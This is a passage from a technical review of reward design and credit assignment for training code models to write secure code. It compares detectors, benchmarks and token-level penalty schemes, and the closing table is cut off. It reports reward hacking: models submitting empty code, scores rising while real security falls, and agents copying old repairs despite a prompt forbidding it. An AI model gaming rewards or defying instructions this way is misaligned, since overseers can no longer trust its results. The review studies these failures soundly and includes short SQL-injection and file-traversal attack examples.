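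In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores code block by block, where a block is roughly the code between two blank lines. Each score ranges from −1 to 1 and takes into account all the code before the block. To label the training data, they compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and marked the blocks that the repair had changed. A repair that only inserts a missing check changes no existing line, so this rule alone would leave the old function with no block marked as vulnerable.

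The detector's accuracy was 96.8% on PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable functions paired with their repairs, but 72% on SVEN, a small set labelled by people. On PreciseBugs, which includes programs of over 20,000 tokens, it caught 67% of the vulnerable programs, and 53% of its warnings were correct. Yu and colleagues used the detector's scores to choose among candidate programs, not to train a code-writing model.

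Wang and colleagues instead rewarded their SecureVibe agents for passing security tests. However, a test can require one particular defence, as many of the original SusVibes tests did. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this by having a model write tests that check the effect of an attack. For example, if an intruder must not see a page, the test accepts either a redirection or an error message. The team keeps a set of tests only if the project's old vulnerable code fails it and the repaired code passes.

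On tasks that already had human-written security tests, this procedure produced about three times as many tests and reduced false alarms by 83%. Training with the new tests raised a small Qwen model's SecPass by 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 points for the human-written tests. The team has not yet used the tests as a reward in reinforcement learning. In 5,174 SusVibes runs with the project history and network left available, agents copied the project's old repair 16% of the time, although the prompt forbade it.

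### How FALCON attacks a program

Le and colleagues' method, FALCON, produces its own attacks. It first lists the functions, methods and classes that the agent has changed. For each one, a language model writes several short scripts that call it with hostile input and record what happens. The model is not allowed to state the correct result or whether the code is secure.

A script for the order search might pass the label `x' OR 'a'='a` and record the query that reaches the database. For code that reads files, the script might place a file containing a distinctive marker outside the permitted folder, then try to read it through the function. If the function returns the marker, it has read a file outside that folder.

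The second step checks that the attack hit the real code. A script could define its own version of the function and attack that, or open the forbidden file itself and report a leak. FALCON parses each script before running it and rejects any that replace the target or perform the sensitive operation themselves. After the run, it requires the record of function calls to show that the target ran and produced the suspicious event. These checks rejected 11% of 24,515 scripts on SusVibes.

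The verdict comes from the execution trace, which records inputs, outputs, errors, function calls and side effects. A crash caused by a memory error counts as a vulnerability. Otherwise, 21 fixed rules test for signs of particular attacks. The rule for SQL injection fires if the hostile text appears inside the query itself and is not passed as a separate parameter. The joined query would trigger this rule, while the safe query would not.

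If the rules are inconclusive, a language model reads the trace without seeing the code. Le and colleagues leave out this last stage when they use FALCON as a training reward. They treat undecided cases as secure because repeated false alarms would push the model being trained towards overcautious code that works less well.

They tested the verdict step on CWEval, using code written by three GPT models. The table gives the share of vulnerable cases each detector caught, the share of secure cases it wrongly flagged, and its overall accuracy.

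| Detector | Input | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, crash check only | trace | 68.3% | 2.2% | 83.1% |
| FALCON, crash check and rules | trace | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| FALCON with GPT-5 mini as judge | trace | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | trace | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | trace | 71.0% | 3.5% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
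| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | source code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 67.2% |
| CodeQL | source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.2 did much better with a trace than with the source code, which supports the idea that judging one observed run is easier than imagining all possible runs. But the comparison favours FALCON because the attack inputs came from CWEval and had known results, so FALCON only had to interpret what happened. CodeQL and the models reading source code had to find the weakness without seeing an attack.

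Finding an attack is much less reliable. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for one script per target, it found a successful attack in 20% of CWEval tasks. Asking for 10 to 20 scripts doubled that to 40%, so a single script had missed at least half of the vulnerable programs. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 17%. A still smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the scripts for the training experiments, but Le and colleagues report no comparable figure for it. Even if FALCON's verdicts are 97.5% accurate, it still rewards a vulnerable program as secure whenever none of the scripts exposes the flaw.

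### Rewards for code that does nothing

An empty program has no vulnerabilities. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded only security, and the model learned to submit empty code or comments. REAL therefore averages the security score with the share of functional tests passed. Le and colleagues do the same, giving each part half the weight:

```text
reward  =  0.5 × share of tests passed  +  0.5 × security score
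```

The security score is 1 if the detector raises no alarm and 0 if it does. A program that works perfectly but contains a detected vulnerability earns 0.5, the same as one that fails every test but raises no alarm. Suppose one of eight attempts works securely, three work but have detected vulnerabilities, and four fail every test without raising an alarm. The secure attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven each have −0.38, so training discourages the working but vulnerable programs as much as the failed ones.

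REAL limits this tie by giving −1 to code that doesn't run, but a program can run and still fail every test. FALCON's treatment of missing evidence makes the tie more likely, because a function that stops early on every input gives the attack scripts little to find. SecureVibe avoids the tie by giving a negative score to any program that fails the functional tests, even if it passes the security tests.

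SecureCodeRL weights function at 0.6 and security at 0.4 in its reward. In its pilot evaluation, four versions of a small model each wrote 20 programs, and Bandit flagged none of them, so the security part never lowered a score. Three of the four versions passed no tests but still averaged 0.40, the full value of the security part. Between 40% and 85% of each version's programs weren't valid Python, and these also counted as clean. The paper doesn't report how often Bandit found anything during training, so the penalty may have had little effect there as well.

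SecCoderX has no functional tests for its 24,000 training tasks. It compares each program with one that the model wrote for the same task before training, using the number of lines and the similarity of the two syntax trees. Its reward is

```text
reward  =  format  +  security  +  length  +  security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

Correct formatting earns 1 point, and code judged secure earns 2. The length score is 1 for a program of similar length and −2 for one less than half as long. A secure program with a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6 points, and an insecure program of similar length earns 2. An empty program earns the full 2 points for security, but its total is −3.

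This rules out empty answers, but a broken program with the right length and structure can still earn 7.6. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its combined score for function and security on secure-coding benchmarks from 32.5% to 35.8%. Removing the syntax-tree comparison lowered the functional score by 5.6 points but raised security by 2.0 and the combined score slightly. In this experiment, the comparison helped preserve the original program but didn't clearly improve the overall result.

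### Rising rewards and falling security

Le and colleagues compared three of these detectors, changing only the source of the security score. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 SecCodePLT+ tasks, using GRPO with eight attempts per task and repeating each run with three random seeds. They then measured the share of 164 new tasks on which the program passed both functional and security tests, none of which had been used in the reward.

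| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Training reward rose for every model. With the smaller model, however, the held-out scores for REAL and SecCodePRM eventually fell while their training rewards kept rising. This is over-optimization, in which a model improves its score on an imperfect measure at the expense of what the measure was meant to capture.

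REAL's original results may partly hide the problem. Yao and colleagues measured security on the same 164 tasks with the analyser they had trained against, and reported a combined score of 60.4% for their 3-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests and found 38.8%. The two teams also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the gap, but trainers clearly shouldn't use the same detector to reward a model and to grade it.

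Combining REAL and SecCodePRM gave no improvement over REAL alone. Both analyze code without running it, so they may miss many of the same flaws. Adding FALCON to either one helped, and the best result at 7 billion parameters came from FALCON with SecCodePRM. FALCON's scripted attacks may expose flaws that the other two miss, though they may also fail to trigger some that the other two catch.

Even without training, code can score better on a security detector without doing better on hidden tests. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval solutions over five rounds, using feedback from one of four detectors. When a language model judged the source code, the share of programs it rated secure rose by 16 points, but the share that passed the hidden functional and security tests didn't change. When a model wrote complete security tests, including the expected results, the score on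 those tests rose by 11.8 points and the hidden-test score fell by 1.7. Feedback from CodeQL raised the hidden-test score by 6.7 points, and feedback from FALCON raised it by 25.2.

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found a similar gap in a wider comparison of 66 techniques for improving generated code, including prompting, training and repair, on one open model. The security techniques reduced detector warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. Only one of the 66 techniques clearly beat the simple method of generating several programs and keeping the one ranked best, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

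### Security tests, hints and noise

Among these experiments, only SecureVibe used reinforcement learning on agents that work in a whole repository. Wang and colleagues started with Qwen 3.5 35B and fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a stronger model. They trained one version only on coding attempts that passed both functional and security tests, and another on a mixture that also included planning for security risks and writing security tests.

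They then continued training in two ways. The first used GRPO with a reward for passing the tests. In the second, the model made an attempt from the ordinary request, and a copy of the model reread the attempt with detailed security hints, such as an input that would trigger the weakness and how a safe program should respond. The copy calculated how likely each token would be given the hints, and training moved the original model towards those probabilities. The second method gives feedback on individual tokens, even when every attempt at a task earns the same reward.

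The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs. PatchEval-Gen asks for features in existing projects, while AutoBaxBench asks for new web backends.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen FuncPass | PatchEval-Gen SecPass | AutoBaxBench FuncPass | AutoBaxBench SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 ± 4.0 | 13.3 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 0.1 | 18.5 ± 1.0 |
| Secure attempts only | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 9.3 ± 1.5 | 48.1 ± 1.5 | 27.9 ± 2.2 |
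| Secure attempts, then GRPO | 64.0 ± 3.6 | 12.7 ± 2.5 | 48.3 ± 2.5 | 28.3 ± 1.2 |
| Mixed tasks | 62.0 ± 1.0 | 12.7 ± 1.2 | 47.7 ± 2.7 | 32.2 ± 2.0 |
| Mixed tasks, then GRPO | 60.7 ± 3.5 | 14.0 ± 1.0 | 51.0 ± 0.8 | 33.9 ± 0.7 |
| Mixed tasks, then hints | 60.0 ± 2.7 | 15.3 ± 0.6 | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 32.9 ± 0.5 |

Training only on attempts that had passed the security tests lowered SecPass on PatchEval-Gen by four points. The model may have learned how to finish features without learning which risks to look for. The same training raised SecPass on AutoBaxBench by more than nine points, so the harm was specific to one kind of task.

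The large gains on AutoBaxBench came from fine-tuning. Adding GRPO to the mixed training raised SecPass by only 1.7 points on AutoBaxBench and 1.3 on PatchEval-Gen, both within the noise. On PatchEval-Gen, the hints raised the score by two points over the untrained model, or two tasks in a hundred, barely more than the usual variation between runs. The apparent drop in FuncPass with the hints is also within the noise.

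The table may also overstate how well GRPO and the hints work. Wang and colleagues used half of PatchEval-Gen and a quarter of AutoBaxBench for fine-tuning, and the remaining tasks for GRPO and the hints. The numbers of tasks imply that they also evaluated the methods on those remaining tasks, which were new to the fine-tuned models but had already been used for the other two methods.

SusVibes provides a cleaner test because none of its tasks appeared in training. Wang and colleagues looked at 78 tasks whose weakness types were also absent from training. The untrained model solved 6 of them securely, the fine-tuned model 10, the GRPO version 12 and the hint-guided version 15. The improvement from 6 to 15 was statistically significant, but the three-task difference between the GRPO and hint-guided versions is small.

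The effect of the reward depended on how often the agent succeeded. On AutoBaxBench, about 30% of attempts during GRPO passed both kinds of test, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. For one weakness, unsafe file uploads, no attempt succeeded, so GRPO had no secure solution to reinforce. The hints can help in these cases because the copy can favour a safer token that the original model rarely chose.

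Hints that described a concrete attack, much as FALCON's feedback does, worked better than hints that only named the weakness, which helped very little. Rewarding agents for security work in general would probably be a poor substitute for such specific feedback. Among working SusVibes solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, those whose trajectories included any kind of security testing were somewhat less likely to be secure, while testing aimed at the actual weakness was associated with better results.

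### The detector or the placement of its signal

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) blames where the penalty is placed, because a low score for a whole program doesn't identify the token that caused the problem, such as a call to the unsafe C function `strcpy`. Comparing several attempts can partly make up for this, particularly when the programs are short.

The experiments so far provide much stronger evidence that the detector is the limit than that reward placement is. When Le and colleagues changed the detector but kept the training method and reward placement the same, the held-out score changed by 14 points for the larger model and 20 for the smaller one. The GRPO reward was a single number for each program, even when it came from SecCodePRM's separate block scores, but placing it more precisely wouldn't have corrected the detector's mistakes.

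The repair experiments support the same conclusion because they involve no division of reward. On SusVibes, FALCON gave the agent the input that had exposed a flaw and a record of what happened, which is more precise feedback than any score. Averaged over three agent programs, GPT-5.4's SecPass rose only from 20.3% to 25.3%, while its FuncPass was 71%, so most of its working solutions were still vulnerable. Either the attacks had missed the flaws or the agent had failed to fix them.

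Where the penalty lands could still become a serious limit in long attempts. Le and colleagues trained on programs of at most 2,048 tokens, while SecureVibe allowed up to 128,000. The small gains from GRPO in SecureVibe could mean the penalty was spread over too many tokens, but they could equally reflect the lack of secure solutions. SecureVibe's hint-guided version places feedback on individual tokens, but it also gives the teacher extra information about the weakness, so its results can't show which of the two helped. SRCode assigns rewards to tokens directly, which makes it closer to a test of whether placement matters.

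Some of the detectors produce information about where a flaw is, but these rewards discard it. REAL's analyser traces the path from the user's input to the database call, FALCON attacks a specific function, and SecCodePRM scores each block. A trainer could use any of this information to direct the penalty, provided that the warning is correct and the code at fault is present.

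## Methods that divide credit by code structure or by step

Several methods assign more of the reward or penalty to some lines, functions or steps than to others. They choose where to assign it by comparing a failing program with a correct one, tracing which functions ran, grouping similar commands, or asking a language model to locate the mistake. Most aim to make models better programmers or agents, and only SRCode aims at secure code. Their results still show how precisely a trainer can place a penalty, what information that requires, and how much it helps.

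### The point where a failing program goes wrong

Kumar and colleagues call their method execution-grounded credit assignment (EGCA). It needs a correct reference solution for every training problem, though the model never imitates that solution. A debugging model first reads the reference and lists constraints, such as which data structures a program may use. The trained model then writes 16 programs per problem, and the training program distributes each one's advantage A according to how the program fared:

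```text
passes all tests, or breaks a constraint:   A / (all tokens),               on every token
error when compiling or running:            A / (tokens at the error),      zero elsewhere
runs but fails a test:                      A / (tokens at the divergence), zero elsewhere
```

EGCA finds the divergence by running the failing program and the reference on the input of the first failed test. It divides each run into blocks, about 12 per program on average, and records the program's state after each one. The divergence is the earliest block where the two states differ. Matching blocks between different programs is unreliable, so the debugging model makes the final choice from the two records. If a program's syntax tree and control flow differ too much from the reference's, a block-by-block comparison would mean little, so EGCA counts the program as breaking a constraint.

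In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a program meant to find the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list compares numbers with `>=` instead of `>`. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5, it returns 4 instead of 3. Its run matches a correct program's run until it compares the two 3s, so the whole penalty falls on the tokens around the comparison. Ordinary GRPO would penalize the loops and the return statement as much as the comparison.

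A DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 82.1% of HumanEval and 68.9% of MBPP after training with EGCA, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% after training with GRPO. The HumanEval gain is about five of 164 problems, and the paper gives no error ranges. The GRPO runs also lacked the constraints, so better placement of the advantage may not explain the whole gain. A more informative comparison moved the advantage to other places in programs that ran but failed a test.

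| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First divergence | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Last divergence | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| Random block that ran | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Every token | 79.0% | 67.4% |

Putting the advantage on a random block did about as well as spreading it evenly. Concentrating the advantage seems to help only when it is placed on the right code, although the differences are small enough that repeating the experiment would be useful.

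The debugging model also matters. Kumar and colleagues report that a model trained with a debugger of only 1.5 billion parameters scored 78.9% on HumanEval, eight points above the debugger's own score. They take this as evidence that the model isn't simply absorbing the debugger's skill. But that score is no better than plain GRPO's, and the MBPP score of 66.1% is worse, so a weak debugger apparently removes the method's benefit.

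### Scoring the edited lines

BOOSTAPR, the program-repair method of Li and colleagues, works without a reference solution. The model writes a patch, a list of lines to delete and add. One reward model scores the whole patch, and another, the allocator, scores each unbroken run of edited lines, called a span. The span scores become shares of the patch's score:

```text
share of a span  =  exp(span score / 0.5)  /  sum of exp(score / 0.5) over all spans
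token reward     =  patch score × share of its span / number of tokens in the span
```

If three spans score 2, 1 and 0, they get about 87%, 12% and 2% of the patch's score. File headers and unchanged lines get nothing. A malformed patch also gets a fixed penalty on its last token.

The allocator learns to recognize bad spans from failed patches. When a test fails, Python prints a stack trace, which lists the chain of function calls that led to the failure. Any edited line on that chain counts as a bad example. The trace identified the line directly for 62% of the 9,248 labelled spans from failing patches. For 27%, the team could only blame edited functions that appeared in the trace, and for the remaining 11% it labelled all spans alike. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of the direct labels and 64% of the function-level ones.

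Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares rewards with a second model's predictions instead of a group average. Adding the allocator raised the share of repaired bugs on SWE-bench Verified from 38.3% to 40.7%, a gain of 2.4 points (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). On Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, the share rose from 19.2% to 24.8%, even though all the training bugs were in Python. They trained each version three times, so these gains are better supported than EGCA's.

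The team also tried other units of credit. Spreading the reward evenly over tokens gave 37.6% on SWE-bench Verified, dividing it by statement gave 40.3%, and dividing it by edited line gave 40.7%. Using statements therefore brought no benefit over using edited lines, and it requires a parser for each programming language, while edited lines can be found from the patch alone. On the Java bugs, statements did worse than lines (22.1% compared with 24.8%), perhaps because the method falls back on something cruder when no parser works.

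During PPO, the allocator divides a score from a model that uses only the patch to predict how well it would do when applied and tested. The allocator concentrates that model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

### Weighting the functions that ran

A stack trace can also identify code that worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model to write web pages and small browser games. An agent clicks and types its way through each page, and a judge decides from the screenshots whether each action succeeded. For successful actions, the browser reports which functions were active. The method, Action-Trace Credit, then adjusts the weight of those functions' tokens:

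```text
c  =  0.9 ^ (depth of the function in the call chain)
w  =  1 + 0.5 × c   if the page's advantage is positive
w  =  1 − 0.5 × c   if it is negative
token advantage  =  A × w / (average w over the page)
```

The function at the innermost end of the chain has depth 0, its caller has depth 1, and so on. Tokens outside every recorded chain have a c of zero. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 belong to innermost functions of successful actions. With an advantage of +1, those 200 tokens get +1.36 and the others get +0.91. With −1, they get −0.56 and the others get −1.11, so working code is rewarded more than the rest of a good page and penalized less than the rest of a bad one.

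The method never uses failed actions to choose what to penalize. A button may do nothing because its code is wrong or because the model never wrote the code, and in the second case no trace contains the fault. A missing security check causes the same problem.

Adding Action-Trace Credit raised the score for browser games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. Accuracy on ordinary web pages barely changed (56.8% and 56.9%), but the model reached that level after about 30 training steps instead of 70. The games' looks improved as much as their function, although the traces contain no information about looks. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance could account for part of the gain.

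*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes diagnosed faults directly. A judge compares a generated web application with a list of requirements and identifies the code responsible for each failure. The training program also marks related code, such as the enclosing function and any code that reads or changes the same data. When an application has a negative advantage, tokens in the code the judge identified get three times the usual penalty, and tokens in the related code get one and a half times.

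When the advantage is positive, extra weight on a faulty line would further reinforce the fault, so Jin and colleagues keep blamed code at the normal weight and raise the weight of all other code to 1.2. This limits the damage, but training still reinforces the fault. Their reinforcement learning, which used the token weights as one part of a larger design, raised the pass rate on a benchmark of interactive applications by 14.4 points, to 41.25%.

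### SRCode's rewards for secure tokens

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, apply token-level credit to security. They first fine-tuned models to detect and repair vulnerabilities, mostly with C and C++ evaluation in mind, and then used PPO on tasks that ask for secure code. After the model writes a program, a teacher model marks the tokens that implement something securely. It also looks for vulnerabilities and sets a total penalty according to their number and severity. The reward for each token is

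```text
reward of a token  =  ordinary reward
                      + α                            if the teacher marks it as secure
                      + (total penalty) / (length)   if the program is vulnerable
```

where α is a fixed positive number, the total penalty is negative, and the length is the program's number of tokens. The penalty therefore falls equally on every token of a vulnerable program. Only the praise depends on location.

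In the earlier example of 12 unsafe tokens among 1,000, those tokens would still receive only 1.2% of the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the total penalty is −10, α is 0.1, and the teacher marks 150 other tokens as secure. Those tokens add 15 points of reward, so the program nets +5 despite the vulnerability. The formula doesn't limit the total reward for secure tokens, so a model could in principle offset a vulnerability by adding more code that the teacher marks as secure.

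PPO locates credit even less precisely. A token's advantage includes the discounted rewards of later tokens, minus a second model's prediction of those rewards, so a reward for a bounds check also reaches the code before it. This can help if the earlier code set up the check, but it also rewards unrelated code.

The table shows results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval, unlike CWEval, score security alone.

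| Training | CWEval, C and C++ | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Adding token rewards to PPO turned a slight drop in scores into a gain on all three benchmarks, and the model's general coding scores didn't fall. However, nearly all the paper's CWEval scores for C and C++ match a whole number of tasks out of 52. If the test has 52 tasks, the last two rows differ by only four.

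More seriously, the comparison changes two things at once. Quan and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as lacking an explicit security objective, so the version without token rewards apparently also lacked the teacher's verdicts. The improvement may come from adding security feedback at all, rather than from how the reward is distributed across tokens. A direct test would give both versions the same total reward and penalty for each program, but spread it evenly across tokens in one of them.

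### Grouping shell commands by their syntax

The methods described so far divide credit within a single piece of code. In a long session, a trainer also has to decide which commands deserve credit. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) do this with Action Advantage Assignment (A3), which uses the syntax of the commands.

A parser turns each command into a syntax tree. The training program converts the tree into a signature made up of command names, simplified arguments, and control structures such as loops, so specific paths and values matter little. The distance between two commands is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one signature into the other, divided by the length of the longer signature. For example, one command might search a file and show the first matches, while another searches a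 different file and counts the matches. If each signature has five parts and they differ in one, the distance is 0.2.

A3 groups similar commands that different attempts at the same task ran at the same turn. It also groups sequences of the last two or three commands, and whole episodes. Then it calculates an advantage for each turn from three terms, where R is the attempt's final return:

```text
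episode term:    E  =  (R − median R) / (MAD + ε)
turn residual:   I  =  Σ w × (R − average R of the other attempts in the same group)
tree margin:     δ  =  V(branch) − V(state)
                 M  =  δ + γ × (M at the next turn)
advantage:       A  =  tanh( E + w_I × I + w_M × g × M )
```

The episode term compares the attempt with others at the same task, much as GRPO does, but with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The sum in the turn residual is over command sequences of different lengths, and each length has its own weight w. For the tree margin, a state means a similar history of commands, and a branch means a similar next command from that state. V is the average return of the attempts that went through it, and γ discounts later turns.

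The factor g is n/(n + α), where n is the number of attempts in the group and α is a constant, so the margin gets less weight when the group has few attempts. Before adding the terms, the program divides each by its average size in the batch. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The last two terms give different results if, for example, four attempts start the same task, two begin with a search and succeed, earning 1 each, and two begin by editing a file and fail, earning 0. For the first command, the turn residual is zero in all four attempts, because each attempt earned the same as the other attempt that began the same way. The tree margin compares the average return after each command with the average return from the starting state, which is 0.5, so the search gets +0.5 and the edit gets −0.5.

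Now suppose all four attempts begin with the same search, and two of them succeed. The tree margin is zero because there is only one branch. The turn residual is +0.67 for the two that succeed and −0.67 for the other two, which only repeats the comparison of outcomes. A3 uses syntax to decide which attempts to compare, but both terms depend entirely on returns, so it has no other information about whether a command was good.

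It also doesn't divide credit within a command. Every token of the executed command gets the turn's advantage, and the model's written plan gets none. Su and Wen acknowledge that commands with similar structure can have different effects because of their options, their paths or the files they act on.

The training runs used Qwen3-14B, with four attempts per task and up to six turns per attempt. In the main test, ShellOps, an agent must extract information from files, edit files, or do both. GSPO, like GRPO, gives a whole attempt one advantage, while GiGPO compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts.

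| Training of Qwen3-14B | Text answers | File edits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| GSPO | 25.5% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| GiGPO | 24.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| A3 | 46.5% | 26.5% | 21.9% |

These are large gains, and the syntax comparisons take under 26 milliseconds per batch. But the gains didn't carry over to ShellOps-Pro, a set of 150 harder tasks with about 27 files each. With six turns, A3 scored 22.9%, GSPO 24.4% and GiGPO 27.1%. The paper's headline score of 29.9% was measured with σ-Reveal, a tool that shows the agent the files most likely to matter before it starts. With the same tool, GSPO scored 32.1% and GiGPO 34.0%.

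It is also unclear how much each term helped. In a test on the full mix of tasks, removing the turn residual lowered the score for text answers from 44.5% to 38.2%, and removing the tree margin lowered it to 42.5%. Limiting the residual to the last command gave 34.7%, and limiting it to the last two gave 29.8%, both worse than having no residual. Su and Wen report no repeated runs for these comparisons. Such large swings suggest that either the method is sensitive to this setting or the results are noisy.

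### Steps cited by a judge

A judge can supply information that final returns lack. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that write code to operate the nine apps of AppWorld, a simulated environment. GPT-5.4, the judge, writes a list of criteria for each task, decides whether the attempt met each one, and cites the steps responsible. The reward uses no test of the final result and equals the number of criteria passed minus the number failed, divided by the total of the two.

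The method then divides the attempt's advantage among its steps:

```text
quality of a step:  Q  =  criteria passed / (criteria passed + failed), among those citing it
weight:             w  =  Q        if A is positive or zero
                    w  =  1 − Q    if A is negative
token advantage     =  A × (all tokens × w) / (tokens in the step × sum of all w)
```

Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality. Suppose an attempt has three steps of 100 tokens each, and the judge cites one step for a failure and the other two for successes. If the advantage is −1, every token in the faulty step gets −3 and the rest get zero. If the advantage is +1, tokens in the faulty step get zero and the rest get +1.5. DRACO goes further than the rule of Jin and colleagues because it avoids reinforcing a step that the judge faults in a successful attempt, but it still can't penalize that step.

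DRACO is an unusually clean test of credit placement because Gandhi and colleagues trained versions with the same type of rubric, with and without step credit. When the judge had criteria suited to the attempt, step credit modestly raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, from 82.1% to 85.3% on the standard AppWorld tasks and from 59.3% to 61.5% on harder ones with unfamiliar apps. With a fixed list of criteria, step credit raised the standard score from 81.1% to 81.9% but lowered the harder one from 60.5% to 59.4%.

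### Penalties for diagnosed errors

FAULT, described in *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), can penalize a bad step even when the attempt succeeds. After each attempt, the model diagnoses its own errors. For each error, it names the type and the step, and quotes the step exactly. A program then checks that the quotation appears in that step, which catches invented quotations but doesn't prove that the step was a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned the format from diagnoses that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

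The method then estimates how much each type of error matters. It looks at groups of attempts at the same task and fits a regression that uses the error rates to predict which attempts succeeded. The type most strongly associated with failure gets a price of 1, and the others get proportionally less. A type with no association, or one more common in successes, costs nothing. With these prices, FAULT calculates a penalty for each step:

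```text
error rate:        x_k  =  number of verified errors of type k / number of steps
total penalty:     P    =  λ × min(1, Σ price_k × x_k)
penalty at step t  =  P × (prices of errors at t) / (prices of all errors in the attempt)
score of step t    =  outcome reward − penalty at step t
```

Suppose a 20-step attempt contains an error with weight 1 at step 5 and another with weight 0.5 at step 12. The total penalty is 0.075λ, where λ sets the overall strength. Two thirds of it falls on step 5, one third on step 12, and none on the other 18 steps.

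FAULT compares each step's score with the scores of all steps in the group and with those of steps that other attempts took in similar situations. Scores can therefore differ even when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. In the household tasks described below, 95% of groups gave a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO. FAULT penalized at least one step in 62% of successful attempts. Zhu and colleagues cap the total penalty below the difference in reward between success and failure so that penalties don't outweigh success.

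### Measuring where the penalty lands

Most papers on credit assignment report only whether the trained model performs better. Zhu and colleagues also measured whether the penalty reached the right step. They gave 300 failed attempts to a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, which marked the decisive error in each without seeing the penalties. The decisive error was the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success.

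FAULT put its largest penalty on exactly the judge's step in 82 of the 300 attempts, or 27%. GiGPO did so in 21, and its largest penalty usually came several steps too late. The team also ranked all the steps by penalty and calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the judge's step, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. When a neighbouring step also counted as correct, FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266.

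FAULT clearly beats chance, but its heaviest penalty still missed the exact step nearly three quarters of the time. The benchmark also relies on another language model's judgment, and a failure can have several reasonable explanations. In a separate check before reinforcement learning, the self-diagnosis placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's choice only 48% of the time, below the team's 60% target.

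To measure concentration, the team used the normalized entropy of the credit, which is 0 if one step gets everything and 1 if all steps get the same:

```text
concentration  =  − Σ p_t × log(p_t)  /  log(number of steps)
```

Here p is a step's share of the attempt's total credit, ignoring its sign. The measure averaged 0.29 for FAULT, 0.72 for GiGPO and 0.91 for GRPO. In a 30-step attempt, these values are equivalent to spreading credit evenly over about 3, 12 and 22 steps. FAULT put the entire penalty on one step in 28% of the attempts it penalized. The measurement covers only groups whose attempts all had the same outcome, where GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from, so it doesn't show how the methods compare in groups with mixed outcomes.

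All of this comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent does household chores, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Zhu and colleagues also trained agents to shop in a simulated online store and to answer questions by searching. None of these tasks involves programming. When an agent looks in the same drawer twice, the mistake is visible in a particular step, so it is easier to locate than a security check missing from 200 lines of code.

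With Qwen3-4B, FAULT completed 91.0% of the household tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO from the same fine-tuned starting model. It also led in the shopping task, but in the search task it scored 43.8%, below GiGPO (46.5%) and GRPO (45.7%). Attempts were limited to 30 steps in the household tasks, 15 in shopping and four in search. This pattern fits the expectation that placing credit precisely matters more in longer attempts, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

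An earlier version of FAULT spread the diagnostic penalty over every step of the attempt and completed 77.6% of the household tasks. The 13-point gap between the versions suggests a sizeable benefit from where the penalty is placed, but Zhu and colleagues caution that the runs are not matched controls. The versions also differed in the size of the penalty and in how they combined the scores, and price estimation failed at one point in the earlier run.

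### What each method needs

The table lists what each method needs during training beyond several attempts or a reward for the finished work. Only SRCode has results on security benchmarks, and none of the methods has results on special-casing, test tampering or disabled checks.

| Method | Needs | What it localizes | Tested on security or cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGCA | Reference solution, execution, Python parser, debugging model | Penalty or reward at the first divergence of a failing program | No |
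| BOOSTAPR | Execution with stack traces to train the allocator, patch parser | Reward or penalty on edited lines | No |
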